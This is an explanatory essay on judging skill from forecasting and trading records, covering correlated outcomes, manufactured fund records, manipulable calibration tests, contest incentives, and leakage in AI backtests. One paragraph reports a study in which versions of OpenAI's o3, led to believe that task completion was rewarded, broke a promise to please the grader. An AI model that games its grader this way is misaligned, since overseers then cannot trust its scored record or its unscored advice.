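A few hundred questions can reveal skill only if their outcomes are largely independent. Contest questions often ask whether some change will happen before a deadline, and a year with few changes can resolve many of them the same way. Someone who habitually underestimates the chance of change will then look skilled.

A forecaster whose probabilities are always ten percentage points too low will beat someone who knows the true odds if events happen more than five percentage points less often than those odds imply. With 100 independent questions of the kind Aldous used, the biased forecaster would win about 11% of the time. If shared causes meant that the 100 questions provided only as much information as 25 independent ones, the biased forecaster would win about 27% of the time. Aldous found a similar effect in a simulation where half the contestants always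 guessed too high and half too low. When the outcomes were unbalanced, some of the biased contestants did better than the accurate ones.

A second season helps only if conditions change. A forecaster who benefits from two quiet years in a row will look consistent for the same reason a fund with a popular style does. Spreading the questions over many countries and topics reduces the problem, so the superforecasters' success across a wide range of subjects is more convincing evidence of skill than the number of questions alone. It cannot eliminate the problem, because a war or financial crisis can affect many countries at once.

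### Choosing which questions to answer

On many public forecasting sites, people also choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that this can make an average Brier score misleading. If a forecaster's average score is p(1 − p), answering any question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p will worsen that average in expectation, even if the forecaster knows the probability exactly.

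For example, an average of 0.16 corresponds to p = 20%. A forecaster who wants to protect that average should skip every question with a true probability between 20% and 80%. Any forecast between 40% and 60% will worsen it, whatever happens. But people often need advice most on these uncertain questions.

The difficulty of the questions can easily affect scores more than skill does. Someone who gives a 15% chance to events that really have a 5% chance will average a Brier score of about 0.06, which is better than the 0.25 averaged by someone who correctly gives even bets a 50% chance. Evaluators commonly correct for this by comparing two people only on questions both answered. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) adjusts each score for the average and spread of all scores on the same question.

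When forecasters are compared with one another, Sempere and Lawsen show that someone who knows nothing about a question can beat the average contestant's score by copying the average forecast, because other people's errors partly cancel out. One of them, who ranked in the top 50 on the forecasting site Metaculus, estimated that a newcomer could reach the top 100 there within a few months by copying the crowd. At least one of the site's top ten had a worse record per question than the crowd. The crowd's forecast is therefore a better benchmark than the average contestant, just as a cheap index fund is a better benchmark than the average active fund.

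Most people on these sites also answer too few questions to show skill. Zong and colleagues collected 426,909 predictions from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The predictions came from 23,530 people, who averaged about 18 each. The researchers studied the written explanations of 2,284 people, only 8% of whom had made more than 50 forecasts with explanations. The others averaged about ten.

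Zong and colleagues tried to identify good forecasters from those explanations instead. Their best model distinguished the top 100 forecasters from the bottom 100 with about 75% accuracy, the top 200 from the bottom 200 with 77%, and the top 1,000 from the bottom 1,000 with 65%, compared with 50% by guessing. Better forecasters tended to express more uncertainty, cite outside sources and refer to past events. Explanations could therefore help when a record is short, but the model was trained on rankings based mostly on short records, so some of the forecasters labelled as skilled in its training data were probably lucky.

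### Answers within months

Contests can collect hundreds of outcomes quickly because their questions are about the near future. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) cites a typical question from August 2020, which asked whether Benjamin Netanyahu would cease to be Israel's prime minister before January 1, 2021. The Good Judgment Project's evidence likewise comes mainly from questions it could score within a season or soon after.

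Tetlock's earlier experts, who made forecasts up to five years ahead, did much worse against simple benchmarks. The longer horizon may be part of the reason, but the two projects also differed in their participants, training and teamwork. A contest with a thousand five-year questions would still produce no scores for five years. Grinold's rule doesn't help with this delay, because it counts independent bets regardless of how long each one lasts.

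## The view that no record is enough because records can be manufactured

A manager without skill can manufacture a good record by taking risks that earn a little in most years and lose everything in a rare bad one. Until the bad year comes, every extra year makes the record look better. The calculations so far don't account for this because they treat luck as outside the manager's control, so that a long enough record will average it out.

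### A perfect record without skill

*The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a fictional hedge fund manager called Oz, who starts with $100 million and promises to beat Treasury bills by ten percentage points a year. Oz sells options on an event that the market gives a 10% chance of happening within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the S&P 500. Each option pays its buyer $1 million if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so its fair price is $100,000. Oz sells 111 of them for about $11 million and puts this and the original $100 million in Treasury bills to cover the possible payout.

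Nine times out of ten, the event doesn't happen and the fund keeps the $11 million. With 4% interest, it ends the year with about $115.5 million. If the event does happen, the buyers take about $111 million and the investors are left with only the interest. Apart from that interest, Oz has made a fair bet, with a 90% chance of gaining 11% and a 10% chance of losing everything.

If 1,000 managers without skill each made such a bet every year, on unrelated events, about 590 would have a perfect record after five years and 349 after ten. Among the 1,024 people flipping coins, only one had a perfect record after ten flips. With the usual hedge fund fees of 2% of assets plus 20% of gains above the benchmark, Oz can expect to earn more than $19 million in five years, even allowing for the chance of a crash. After a crash, Oz can open another fund under a new name, and the failure won't appear in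 a database that drops closed funds.

Foster and Young prove that an unskilled manager can copy any series of returns above a benchmark in this way. The chance of success is one divided by the factor by which the copied fund outgrows the benchmark. A fund that beats its benchmark by 3% a year outgrows it by a factor of 1.34 in ten years, so an unskilled manager has a 74% chance of copying its returns for that long.

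| Yearly margin copied | Chance of lasting 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

Modest outperformance is the easiest to fake, and it is also what good managers achieve. Asking for daily returns doesn't help, because a manager who is faking can split the yearly bet into 365 small ones with the same overall chance of survival.

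An investor who suspects every unskilled manager of faking will learn very little from a good record. If a skilled manager would certainly have beaten the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years, and an imitator had a 74% chance of doing so, the record multiplies the odds of skill by only 1.34. An investor who initially saw a 5% chance that the manager was skilled would raise it to less than 7%, and would need about 200 years of such returns to reach 95%. If only one unskilled manager in twenty would fake, the same ten years could raise the chance to 59% at most. The value of a smooth record therefore depends on how common faking is, which the record doesn't show.

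Nobody knows how common manufactured records are, but strategies that can produce them exist. Foster and Young cite an example by the economist Andrew Lo, in which a fund sells insurance against a fall of more than about 7% in the S&P 500 over the next one to three months. They also cite research showing that the returns of many hedge funds that trade shares resemble those from selling such insurance, though this doesn't prove that the managers meant to deceive anyone. Investors lose just as much if a manager sincerely mistakes the income from such insurance for skill.

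### Why pay does not screen managers out

Investors could try offering a contract that only a skilled manager would accept. One option is to pay the manager nothing for ten years, and then 20% of the gains above the benchmark. If the benchmark doubles in that time, an imitator who fakes a 3% annual margin on $100 million has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million and otherwise gets nothing. The scheme costs almost nothing to set up, so the delay is a weak deterrent. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund is not much better, because they can cancel the risk with opposite bets elsewhere.

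Penalties don't deter imitators if fees are high enough to attract skilled managers. Suppose managers must deposit $10 million, which they lose if the fund collapses. A skilled manager could have invested that money and ended up $3.4 million ahead of the benchmark after ten years, so they would need at least $3.4 million in fees to accept the terms. At that fee, an imitator has a 74% chance of gaining $3.4 million and a 26% chance of losing $10 million. The expected gain and expected loss are both about $2.6 million, so the imitator breaks even on average. A larger deposit doesn't change this, because the skilled manager then needs a higher fee as well.

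The argument assumes that imitators care only about their average gain. Many people would refuse a one-in-four chance of losing $10 million, so a penalty should deter some imitators. But the journal version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes generally that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones on their returns alone. Postponing bonuses or reclaiming them after losses leaves room for abuse unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategy.

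### Testing for losses that have not happened

Anyone who saw Oz's positions would find 111 options that could wipe out the fund. Real cases can be harder to spot, and Foster and Young warn that managers can use derivatives to get around most measures of risk. Investors can also limit what a manager may trade. *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, by Farnsworth and two co-authors, shows that such limits are essential, because otherwise managers can undo the incentives in their own pay.

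When investors can see only returns, they can use a stricter test. *A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) derives one from Markov's inequality. If a quantity can never be negative and averages 1, it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 1. A fund without skill multiplies its investors' money by 1 on average, relative to the market, however it hides its risks. To pass at the 5% level, a fund therefore has to turn its investors' money into 20 times what it would have grown to in the market, which takes about 100 years if the fund beats the market by 3% a year.

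Foster and colleagues tried this on an invented fund that holds the S&P 500 and makes an extra bet every six months. The bet adds 2% about 98% of the time and otherwise bankrupts the fund. The ordinary test gave a t-statistic of 17, which would normally put skill beyond doubt. The new test gave a p-value of 0.14, too high to rule out luck. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, passed both tests, but its p-value rose from 0.00005 on the ordinary test to 0.013 on the new one.

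A less demanding variant of the test calculates how much an investor would have made by borrowing to buy more of the fund, which turns a small, steady edge into rapid growth. If returns follow a bell curve and the investor borrows the ideal amount, a fund passes at the 5% level with a t-statistic of 2.45, compared with 1.64 on the ordinary one-sided test. At an information ratio of 0.4, passing takes about 37 years, compared with 17 on the ordinary test. But the calculation includes the cost of insuring the borrowed position against ruin. That insurance is cheap for a well-known share like Berkshire, but an insurer could hardly price it for a secretive fund that might be hiding the risk of a crash.

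The variant gives Berkshire a p-value of 0.00095, but Foster and colleagues point out that they chose the company because it had done so well. If it was the best of 500 shares, the corrected p-value is 0.475.

The tester also has to fix the end date beforehand. Foster and colleagues describe a fund that doubled its exposure to the American stock market from 1926 to mid-1968, then bet against the market just as heavily until 2010. Over the whole period its returns had no correlation with the market, so the usual adjustment for market risk removed nothing. But by mid-1968 the fund had grown 226-fold, and a tester who used its highest value would have mistaken gains from doubled market exposure for skill.

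### Forecasts that pass any test

Forecasters can manufacture records too. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example of how a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a test. The test checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. The forecaster starts with 50%, then answers 100% whenever the past forecasts add up to less than the number of rainy days so far, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half a day. After 100 days, the average forecast is therefore within half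 a percentage point of the share of rainy days, even though the forecasts are useless for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

This trick would fail a full calibration test if many of the days with a 100% forecast stayed dry. Any fixed rule has the same weakness, because the weather might be dry whenever the rule gives rain a chance of 50% or more and wet whenever it gives less. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids this by choosing forecasts partly at random.

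Replacing calibration with a stricter test doesn't solve the problem. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that if a test reliably passes a true expert, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it on any sequence of outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this to tests that can reject a forecaster at any point, using only the forecasts and outcomes so far. If such a test passes a true expert 95% of the time, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as desired. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, proved much the same for almost any test of day-by-day forecasts, even one applied to an infinitely long record.

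The proofs treat forecasting as a game against nature, in which nature chooses the weather and the forecaster wins by passing the test. Suppose nature had to reveal its method in advance, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could announce those odds and would then have a true expert's 95% chance of passing. The minimax theorem covers games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can randomize. Under certain technical conditions, a player who could secure a 95% chance of winning after learning the opponent's method can secure almost the same chance without learning it. So some way of randomizing forecasts must pass about 95% of the time, whatever the weather.

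In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who knows how often the opponent chooses each move can at least break even on average. Players can also do this without knowing anything about the opponent, by choosing each move a third of the time.

Shmaya's proof, however, shows only that a winning method exists, not how to find it. The ignorant forecaster also has to know the test, or at least how likely the tester is to choose each of several tests. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single method of randomizing can pass every test of this kind, so keeping the test secret offers some protection.

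More importantly, these tests have to pass a true expert in any possible world, including one where rain is a daily coin flip and the best forecast is always 50%. Contest organizers instead check whether a forecaster's Brier score beats a benchmark. In the coin-flip world, the trick of answering 0% or 100% gets an average Brier score of about 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A true expert couldn't beat the benchmark there either, but users would lose nothing by rejecting one whose forecasts are no better than 50%. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* makes the related objection that this research doesn't specify how anyone benefits from learning whether an expert is informed.

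### Tests that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass

Comparing two forecasters removes much of the difficulty. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008 that if one of two experts knows the true odds, a simple test can identify which one, unless their forecasts are nearly the same. The test compares the probabilities the two experts gave to the events that occurred. If the true chance of rain is 70% every day and the ignorant expert always answers 50%, then after 36 days the informed expert will typically have given the observed weather about 20 times the probability that the ignorant expert did. By Markov's inequality, whatever strategy the ignorant expert uses, the chance of that expert finishing a test of fixed length with a 20-fold lead in probability is at most 5%.

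Forecasting contests use the same principle by ranking people on identical questions. But if neither expert knows anything, the test only identifies the better guesser. An ignorant expert can also match an informed one by copying their forecasts or a market price.

A tester can also restrict what an expert may claim. Suppose a stock-picker claims that each pick has at least a 60% chance of beating the market, and the tester requires 550 correct picks out of 1,000. If the claim is true and the picks are independent, the stock-picker will pass about 99.9% of the time. Someone who guesses at random will pass less than 0.1% of the time. Olszewski and Sandroni's result doesn't apply here, because the stock-picker has ruled out probabilities near 50%. It still applies if an expert promises only that every probability will lie between 20% and 80%, since an ignorant forecaster can then hedge with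 probabilities near 50%. However, a tester who restricts claims may reject an honest expert whose forecasts don't fit the restriction.

The tester can do better still if the expert has to supply a complete theory before the test begins. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs such a test, which reliably passes a true expert and which an ignorant one cannot game. The theory must give a forecast for every possible course of events, including those that never happen. Even twenty yes-or-no questions, answered in order, would require about a million forecasts. Human experts rarely provide anything close to this, and many would truthfully say that they can't know next year's odds until next year.

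In 2009, Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster could fool only by solving problems believed to be too hard for any efficient computer program. This shows that the minimax strategy can be impossible to carry out in practice. But their result depends on a specially constructed sequence of outcomes, so it doesn't guarantee that faking a record on elections or share prices would be as hard.

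### Prizes for coming first

Contests can also lead skilled forecasters to distort their answers. The Brier score rewards people for stating their true beliefs, but MacKay points out that a bonus preserves this incentive only if it is proportional to the score. Suppose a forecaster will receive a bonus for an average score of 0.24 or lower on ten questions, each with a 50% chance of resolving yes. Answering 50% each time guarantees a score of 0.25 and no bonus. Choosing randomly between 40% and 60% worsens the expected score to 0.26 but gives a 38% chance of the bonus.

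The threshold therefore rewards exaggeration, as a prize for first place does. Sempere and Lawsen note that Good Judgment recruits superforecasters from the top 2% of its public site, which gives ambitious forecasters another reason to gamble. They also prove that the site's scoring rule sometimes favors people who report a much higher probability than they believe.

Some tactics improve a forecaster's relative score by making other scores worse. Sempere and Lawsen describe how someone could make bad forecasts on the same questions from many fake accounts, which lowers the average that the real account has to beat. Contestants also have a reason to withhold information from rivals or mislead them. In July 2017, Delphi Analytica published a poll that showed the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election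 fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before finishing the day at 70. The political scientist Michael McDonald suspected the poll was fake, intended mainly as a prank but perhaps also to profit from the price change. Delphi Analytica denied trying to move the market.

Reinforcement learning makes behavior that a grader scores highly more common, so it can teach an AI model to please the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run without safety training. They trained copies on documents suggesting either that the grader rewarded finishing a task or that it rewarded honesty, then gave them a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents suggested that finishing was rewarded and 9% when they suggested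 that honesty was, compared with 40% and 24% for an earlier version. When the grader rewards the right behavior, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the intended goal. The experiments didn't involve financial advice, but they suggest that a good record on scored questions could be a poor guide to a model's advice on questions that nobody will score.

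## Whether replaying the past can give an AI a long record quickly

A fund manager needs twenty years to build a twenty-year record, but an AI model can trade the same twenty years in about a day through what investors call a backtest. The developer gives the model the prices and news of a past date, records its decision and moves on to the next date. If the model decides once a week and takes a minute each time, twenty years of decisions take about 17 hours.

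In principle, replaying the past removes the long wait for evidence of skill. Over twenty replayed years, an agent with an information ratio of 0.5 has an expected t-statistic of 2.2. A replay also lets investors compare several models on the same days, which cancels much of the luck they share. But the developer already knows how those years turned out, and the model's training data may include the outcomes too, so a good replayed record is unusually easy to manufacture.

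### Three markets and 91 runs

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six language models on a replay of the American stock market called rta-bench-1. Each model started with $100,000 and could hold up to ten of 56 large companies. After every fifth trading day, it received prices, technical indicators and up to three recent headlines per company, then placed its orders. These went through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs. The 91 runs covered a crash and rebound, a long decline and a rising market. In about half of the runs, codes replaced the companies' names and the dates. The table shows the returns for those runs, along with the returns of some simple alternatives.

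| Period | S&P 500 index fund | Averages of the six models | Trend-following rule | All 56 companies in equal amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | +67.4% | +40.1% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −5.9% | −12.4% |
| 2026, to November 11 | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | +19.0% | +11.4% |

All six models beat the index in 2022, but this is weak evidence of skill because the agents had only 44% of their money in shares on average. Wang therefore separated each run's alpha from the returns due to its exposure to the market, small companies, growth companies and momentum. These exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and no run had a statistically significant alpha.

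One run could hardly have shown a significant alpha anyway. The standard error was about seven percentage points a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14 points. The average alpha over all runs is better evidence. It was −2.3 points a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7 to 0.1. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the six models' results were independent, though all six traded over the same three periods.

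Wang also scored 9,101 separate purchases and sales, comparing each with the same decision applied to a random company from the same sector on the same day. On average, a run's decisions ranked at the 54th percentile, where chance would give the 50th. Twenty trading days later, the shares the models had bought were ahead of the index by 1.01%, and those they had sold were ahead by 0.94%. Both groups beat the index because Wang's list contains today's largest companies. This form of survivorship bias also explains much of the 40.1% in the table.

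The six models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones. The results provide little evidence about the strongest models or about agents with private data.

### The same model, twice

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can make different trades on the same day. Wang repeated runs with different seeds, the numbers that decide which code stands for which company in a disguised run. Two such runs of one model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Runs with the same seed ended 5.4 points apart, although Wang had also changed the software slightly between some of them. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart.

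If the differences between runs follow a bell curve, two equally good models that run once each will end at least 8.7 points apart about 18% of the time. Averaging three runs of each model cuts that chance to about 2%. Repeated runs are therefore an easy way to compare models more fairly. A hundred runs through 2026 would show very precisely how a model does in that year, but the record would still cover only one year of market history.

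### News that arrives too early

A replay is useful only if the agent sees nothing from after the decision. A small mistake can break this rule, an error known as look-ahead. For example, companies often publish results just after the market closes at 4 p.m. If a developer matches news to prices by date alone, a headline from 4:05 p.m. is paired with the closing price that traders set five minutes earlier.

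Wang measured the effect with a rule that bought a company's shares for one day after good news about its earnings or outlook and bet against them after bad news. When headlines were matched by date and trades were made at the close, the rule gained 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade. When headlines were matched by the minute of publication and trades were made at the next opening, it lost 6.7. If each trade had used a tenth of the portfolio, the error would have turned a loss of about 3% into a gain of about 14% in less than a year, before compounding. The 178 headlines published after the close caused the difference. Trades on them appeared to gain 103.0 basis points each under the first method but lost 8.3 under the second.

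The AI agents, however, gained nothing measurable when Wang let them see the evening's headlines early. Their orders still went through at the next opening price, which already reflected the news. Seeing headlines early helps mainly when the replay also lets the agent trade at the price from before the news.

Developers can test their own software for such leaks. Wang's method replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then checks whether everything the agent saw up to that day stays the same. Wang tested the method by planting 48 leaks. Wang first chose days at fixed points in each period, and the method missed 12 leaks, all in 2026, because the agent made no decisions on the days chosen in that year. The method caught all 48 when Wang chose days on which the agent made decisions.

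### Models that have read the answers

Checking the software cannot detect what a model remembers. A language model may have read the outcomes of events that happened before its training cutoff, the date its training data end.

Without giving it any data, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with a cutoff in February 2026, how particular shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, low enough to be due to chance. Under Grinold's rule, a forecaster with a correlation of 0.69 would need only about eight independent bets to reach a t-statistic of 2, so a model trading on such memories would appear highly skilled within weeks.

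GPT-5.6 Luna did not seem to use these memories. Its forecasts were no better when Wang added the companies' names to the data. Across 43 pairs of runs from several models, the runs with real names returned 1.3 points more on average, but they also took more market risk. These results are reassuring about Wang's agents, though a different prompt might lead the models to use the same memories.

A vague memory is enough to distort a forecasting record. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a model whose memory moves its forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the actual outcome. The Brier score then falls by a share of

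w × (2 − w)

Suppose an AI with no memory of the outcome would forecast 40%, and the event happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, the score drops to 0.09. Knowing the answer would bring the score to 0, so this partial memory gives 75% of the possible improvement.

To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on news-style documents that differed only in that one copy's set stated how events turned out. One such document per question improved that copy's average Brier score by about 0.01, and 16 improved it by about 0.04. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and 0.010 on the easiest fifth. Memory therefore helps most with surprising outcomes, where a good forecast would normally be most impressive.

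A drop in a model's scores after its cutoff doesn't prove that it remembered the earlier answers. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models using only questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that none could have read the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, by as much as 0.061, probably because a model knows more about the weeks just after its cutoff than about later months. They also prove that scores alone can't separate this effect from memory, however many questions the model answers.

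Outside information can separate legitimate knowledge from memory of outcomes. Knowledge should fade gradually after the training cutoff, while memory of outcomes should stop abruptly, so a sudden drop in performance at a known cutoff suggests a leak. Another method compares the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the questions were settled. Zhang and Stadie found a drop of 0.078 at the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one comparison, but only 0.034 in a second, which was within the margin of error. They found no significant leak in the other models' forecasts, though the same kind of test detected leaks in two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on programming problems. The forecasting tests could easily miss a leak slightly smaller than about 0.05, which would still be large enough to reorder most rankings of AI forecasters.

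### Twenty years of history, with memory included

An agent's memory of past markets should improve its results in a long replay, so a bad result is more informative than a good one. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two published trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on American stocks from 2004 to 2024. Their system, FINSABER, includes companies that later left the stock exchange. Earlier tests of the two agents had covered six months and five or six well-known stocks.

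FinMem's developers reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla over six months. When Li and colleagues repeated the test, they got 0.93 with one OpenAI model and 0.40 with a larger one. On randomly chosen companies over the two decades, holding the shares returned 6.7% a year, compared with 4.5% for FinAgent and −0.1% for FinMem. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha. FinAgent's highest estimated alpha was 6.6 percentage points a year, on stocks with strong recent returns, but its p-value was 0.35.

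Li and colleagues did not remove the models' memory of those years, but they argue that any leak would have helped the agents, which makes the failure of these two agents convincing. Both agents ran on models from the GPT-4o family, which are now old. If a newer model succeeded in the same replay, it might have done so because it remembered those years.

### Hiding the names

Developers can also disguise the past. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, gave ten models price data for 300 large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026, with codes in place of names and dates. The disguise changed how one model explained its trades. When it could see the names, it bought a distiller as a "liquor leader", although nothing in the price data showed what the company made. Without the names, it wrote only about returns and volatility. When Zhu and colleagues withheld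 the prices too, the model still traded if it had a list of real names, but kept its money in cash if it had only a list of codes.

Five of the ten models beat the index, which returned 36.9%. The best returned 85.3%. But after Zhu and colleagues removed the effects of the market and of nine investment styles, only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive contribution from stock selection, of 0.2 percentage points over the whole period. The other nine models' contributions ranged from −0.7 to −77.8 points. The four worst also traded far more than the rest, turning over their portfolios 73 to 101 times a year. The difference between 0.2 and −0.7 is too small to mean anything after 27 months in one market, but the raw returns clearly revealed little about stock-picking.

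This disguise worked well. When Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the companies from the coded data, even the best model included the right company in its five guesses only 10% of the time. News is much harder to disguise. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, people, dates and price moves from news about American companies, then asked models to pick the right company from four in the same sector. Commercial models succeeded 62% to 74% of the time, compared with 28% for guessing based only on how much news each company usually gets. Details such as a drug approval or the number of stores can still identify a company, and removing them would remove the news itself.

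A model can recognize a company without remembering its returns. One of these models ranked price moves about equally well with and without the disguise. Still, a developer cannot assume that hiding the names removes the model's memory.

### Saved web pages

Forecasting questions add another difficulty. AI forecasters usually search the web, and an agent that looks up a question from last October will find articles reporting the answer. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, solve this with Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and settled by December. When each question was new, they saved about 10,000 web pages for it. Agents search these pages instead of the live web, so they cannot find later articles. A model released months later can also work from the same evidence as earlier models.

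| Agent | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 |

Opus 4.6's lead over each of the others is statistically significant. Its score was also stable, averaging 0.130 both times on the 1,367 questions that it answered twice. Individual answers varied much more. When the same agent was run eight times on 200 of the harder questions, its forecasts fell on both sides of 50% for 38% of them. This randomness averages out over so many questions, but not over a year of trading ten stocks. Liptay and colleagues say that the question set can detect score differences of 0.004, but this is somewhat optimistic, since most of their comparisons between agents had margins of error between 0.005 and 0.011.

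A model tested on saved pages can still use what it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff is January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025, so the question set is already unreliable for that model. All the questions also come from one quarter, so a single run of events could have favored one agent's habits on many of them. And someone has to save the pages at the time, so this method cannot produce a twenty-year record now.

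### How little history is left after the cutoff

The safest replay uses only events after the model's cutoff, but there are few of them. When Wang's data ended in November 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna had less than nine months of history that it could not have read about. To reach a t-statistic of 2 in that time, an agent would need an information ratio of about 2.4, well above the 1.0 that Grinold and Kahn call exceptional. Claude Haiku 5.5, with a cutoff in June 2026, had less than five months. Llama 3.2 3B had almost three years, but it was the smallest and oldest of the six models, and in some runs it made only one trade.

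This clean stretch starts again from zero whenever a developer replaces a model with a newer one. Live contests, in which models trade as events happen, avoid the problem of memory, but a model's record in them grows no faster than a human manager's. Researchers can also train special models only on text from before a chosen date, which could give those models clean twenty-year records. But Zhang and Stadie point out that a model with a cutoff early enough for every question would be too outdated to stand in for the one people want to use.

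The short period matters less for forecasting questions that resolve quickly, since Liptay and colleagues collected more than a thousand outcomes in three months.

### A thousand prompts

Even if no information leaks, a developer who can replay twenty years in a day can try hundreds of prompts, models and trading rules and publish only the best. If 1,000 versions of an agent had no skill and their results were independent, the luckiest would be expected to have an information ratio of about 0.73 over twenty years, which is higher than most human managers achieve. Similar prompts produce similar trades, so the real figure would be lower. The deflated Sharpe ratio can correct for this selection if the developer recorded how many versions they tried.

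Wang's experiments show that a prompt can look promising in one study and disappoint in the next. In a pilot study, Wang added four rules to limit risk, such as holding at least 30% cash in uncertain markets. The rules raised returns by 7.3 percentage points on average and helped in eight of nine comparisons. In a second study, with six comparisons using a single model, the same rules lowered returns by 7.5 points. Both results were within the margin of error, but a developer who had stopped after the pilot could have presented the rules as an improvement.

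Dehkordi and colleagues took unusual care to avoid this. They chose their settings on 2025 data, fixed their plan before looking at the 2026 results, and kept the 2026 prices behind a software lock. The model they had trained themselves looked promising in the second half of 2025. Its readings of the news had an average correlation with the day's price moves of 0.055 in the third quarter and 0.065 in the fourth. In the locked 2026 data, the average correlation fell to 0.020, which luck could explain.

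They had tried 545 variants by then, and further searches brought the total to 1,620. The trading conditions that looked good in 2025 came from one of these searches. Of 75 combinations, eight passed a strict test on both quarters, but in 2026 five of the eight pointed the wrong way. Good results in two separate quarters gave little protection against searching too widely.

### What a clean replay is good for

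A clean replay needs a publication time for every input, outcomes that the model cannot have read, and a test period that the developer uses only once. The developer can then show that one agent forecasts better than another on the same questions, as Liptay and colleagues did, and can rule out claims of very large trading skill. The developer cannot confirm an alpha of two percentage points a year, because the clean period lasts only months and the returns are as noisy as a human manager's.

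Replays reveal more about how an agent behaves than about its skill, for the same reason that a fund's volatility can be measured long before its skill can. In Wang's second study of prompts, a rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets cut GPT-5.6 Luna's holdings of shares by 30 percentage points. The cut appeared in all six comparisons, and the largest fall in the portfolio's value was 9.4 points smaller on average. An investor can learn from a few such runs whether an agent will follow a cautious plan.

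In the replay of 2020, the agents also sold shares as the market fell and were slow to buy them back. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery. This evidence comes from a single crash. The models may have read about it, but they did not act on any knowledge of the rebound.

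## What AI forecasting and trading records show so far

A model's memory of the outcomes can distort replays of past events but not live records. Most live records cover only a few months, which is long enough to reveal a large difference in forecasting skill but not a small one.

### Professionals against bots

The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between AI systems, or bots, and ten professional forecasters it chose for their accuracy and clear explanations. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of those questions. According to Metaculus, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

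Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for a team of the ten best bots. It picks those bots by their scores on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions cannot get a bot onto the team. The head-to-head score on each yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to the outcome / probability the professionals gave to it)

If the bots gave a 70% chance to something that happened and the professionals gave it 80%, the bots score −13. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

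| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

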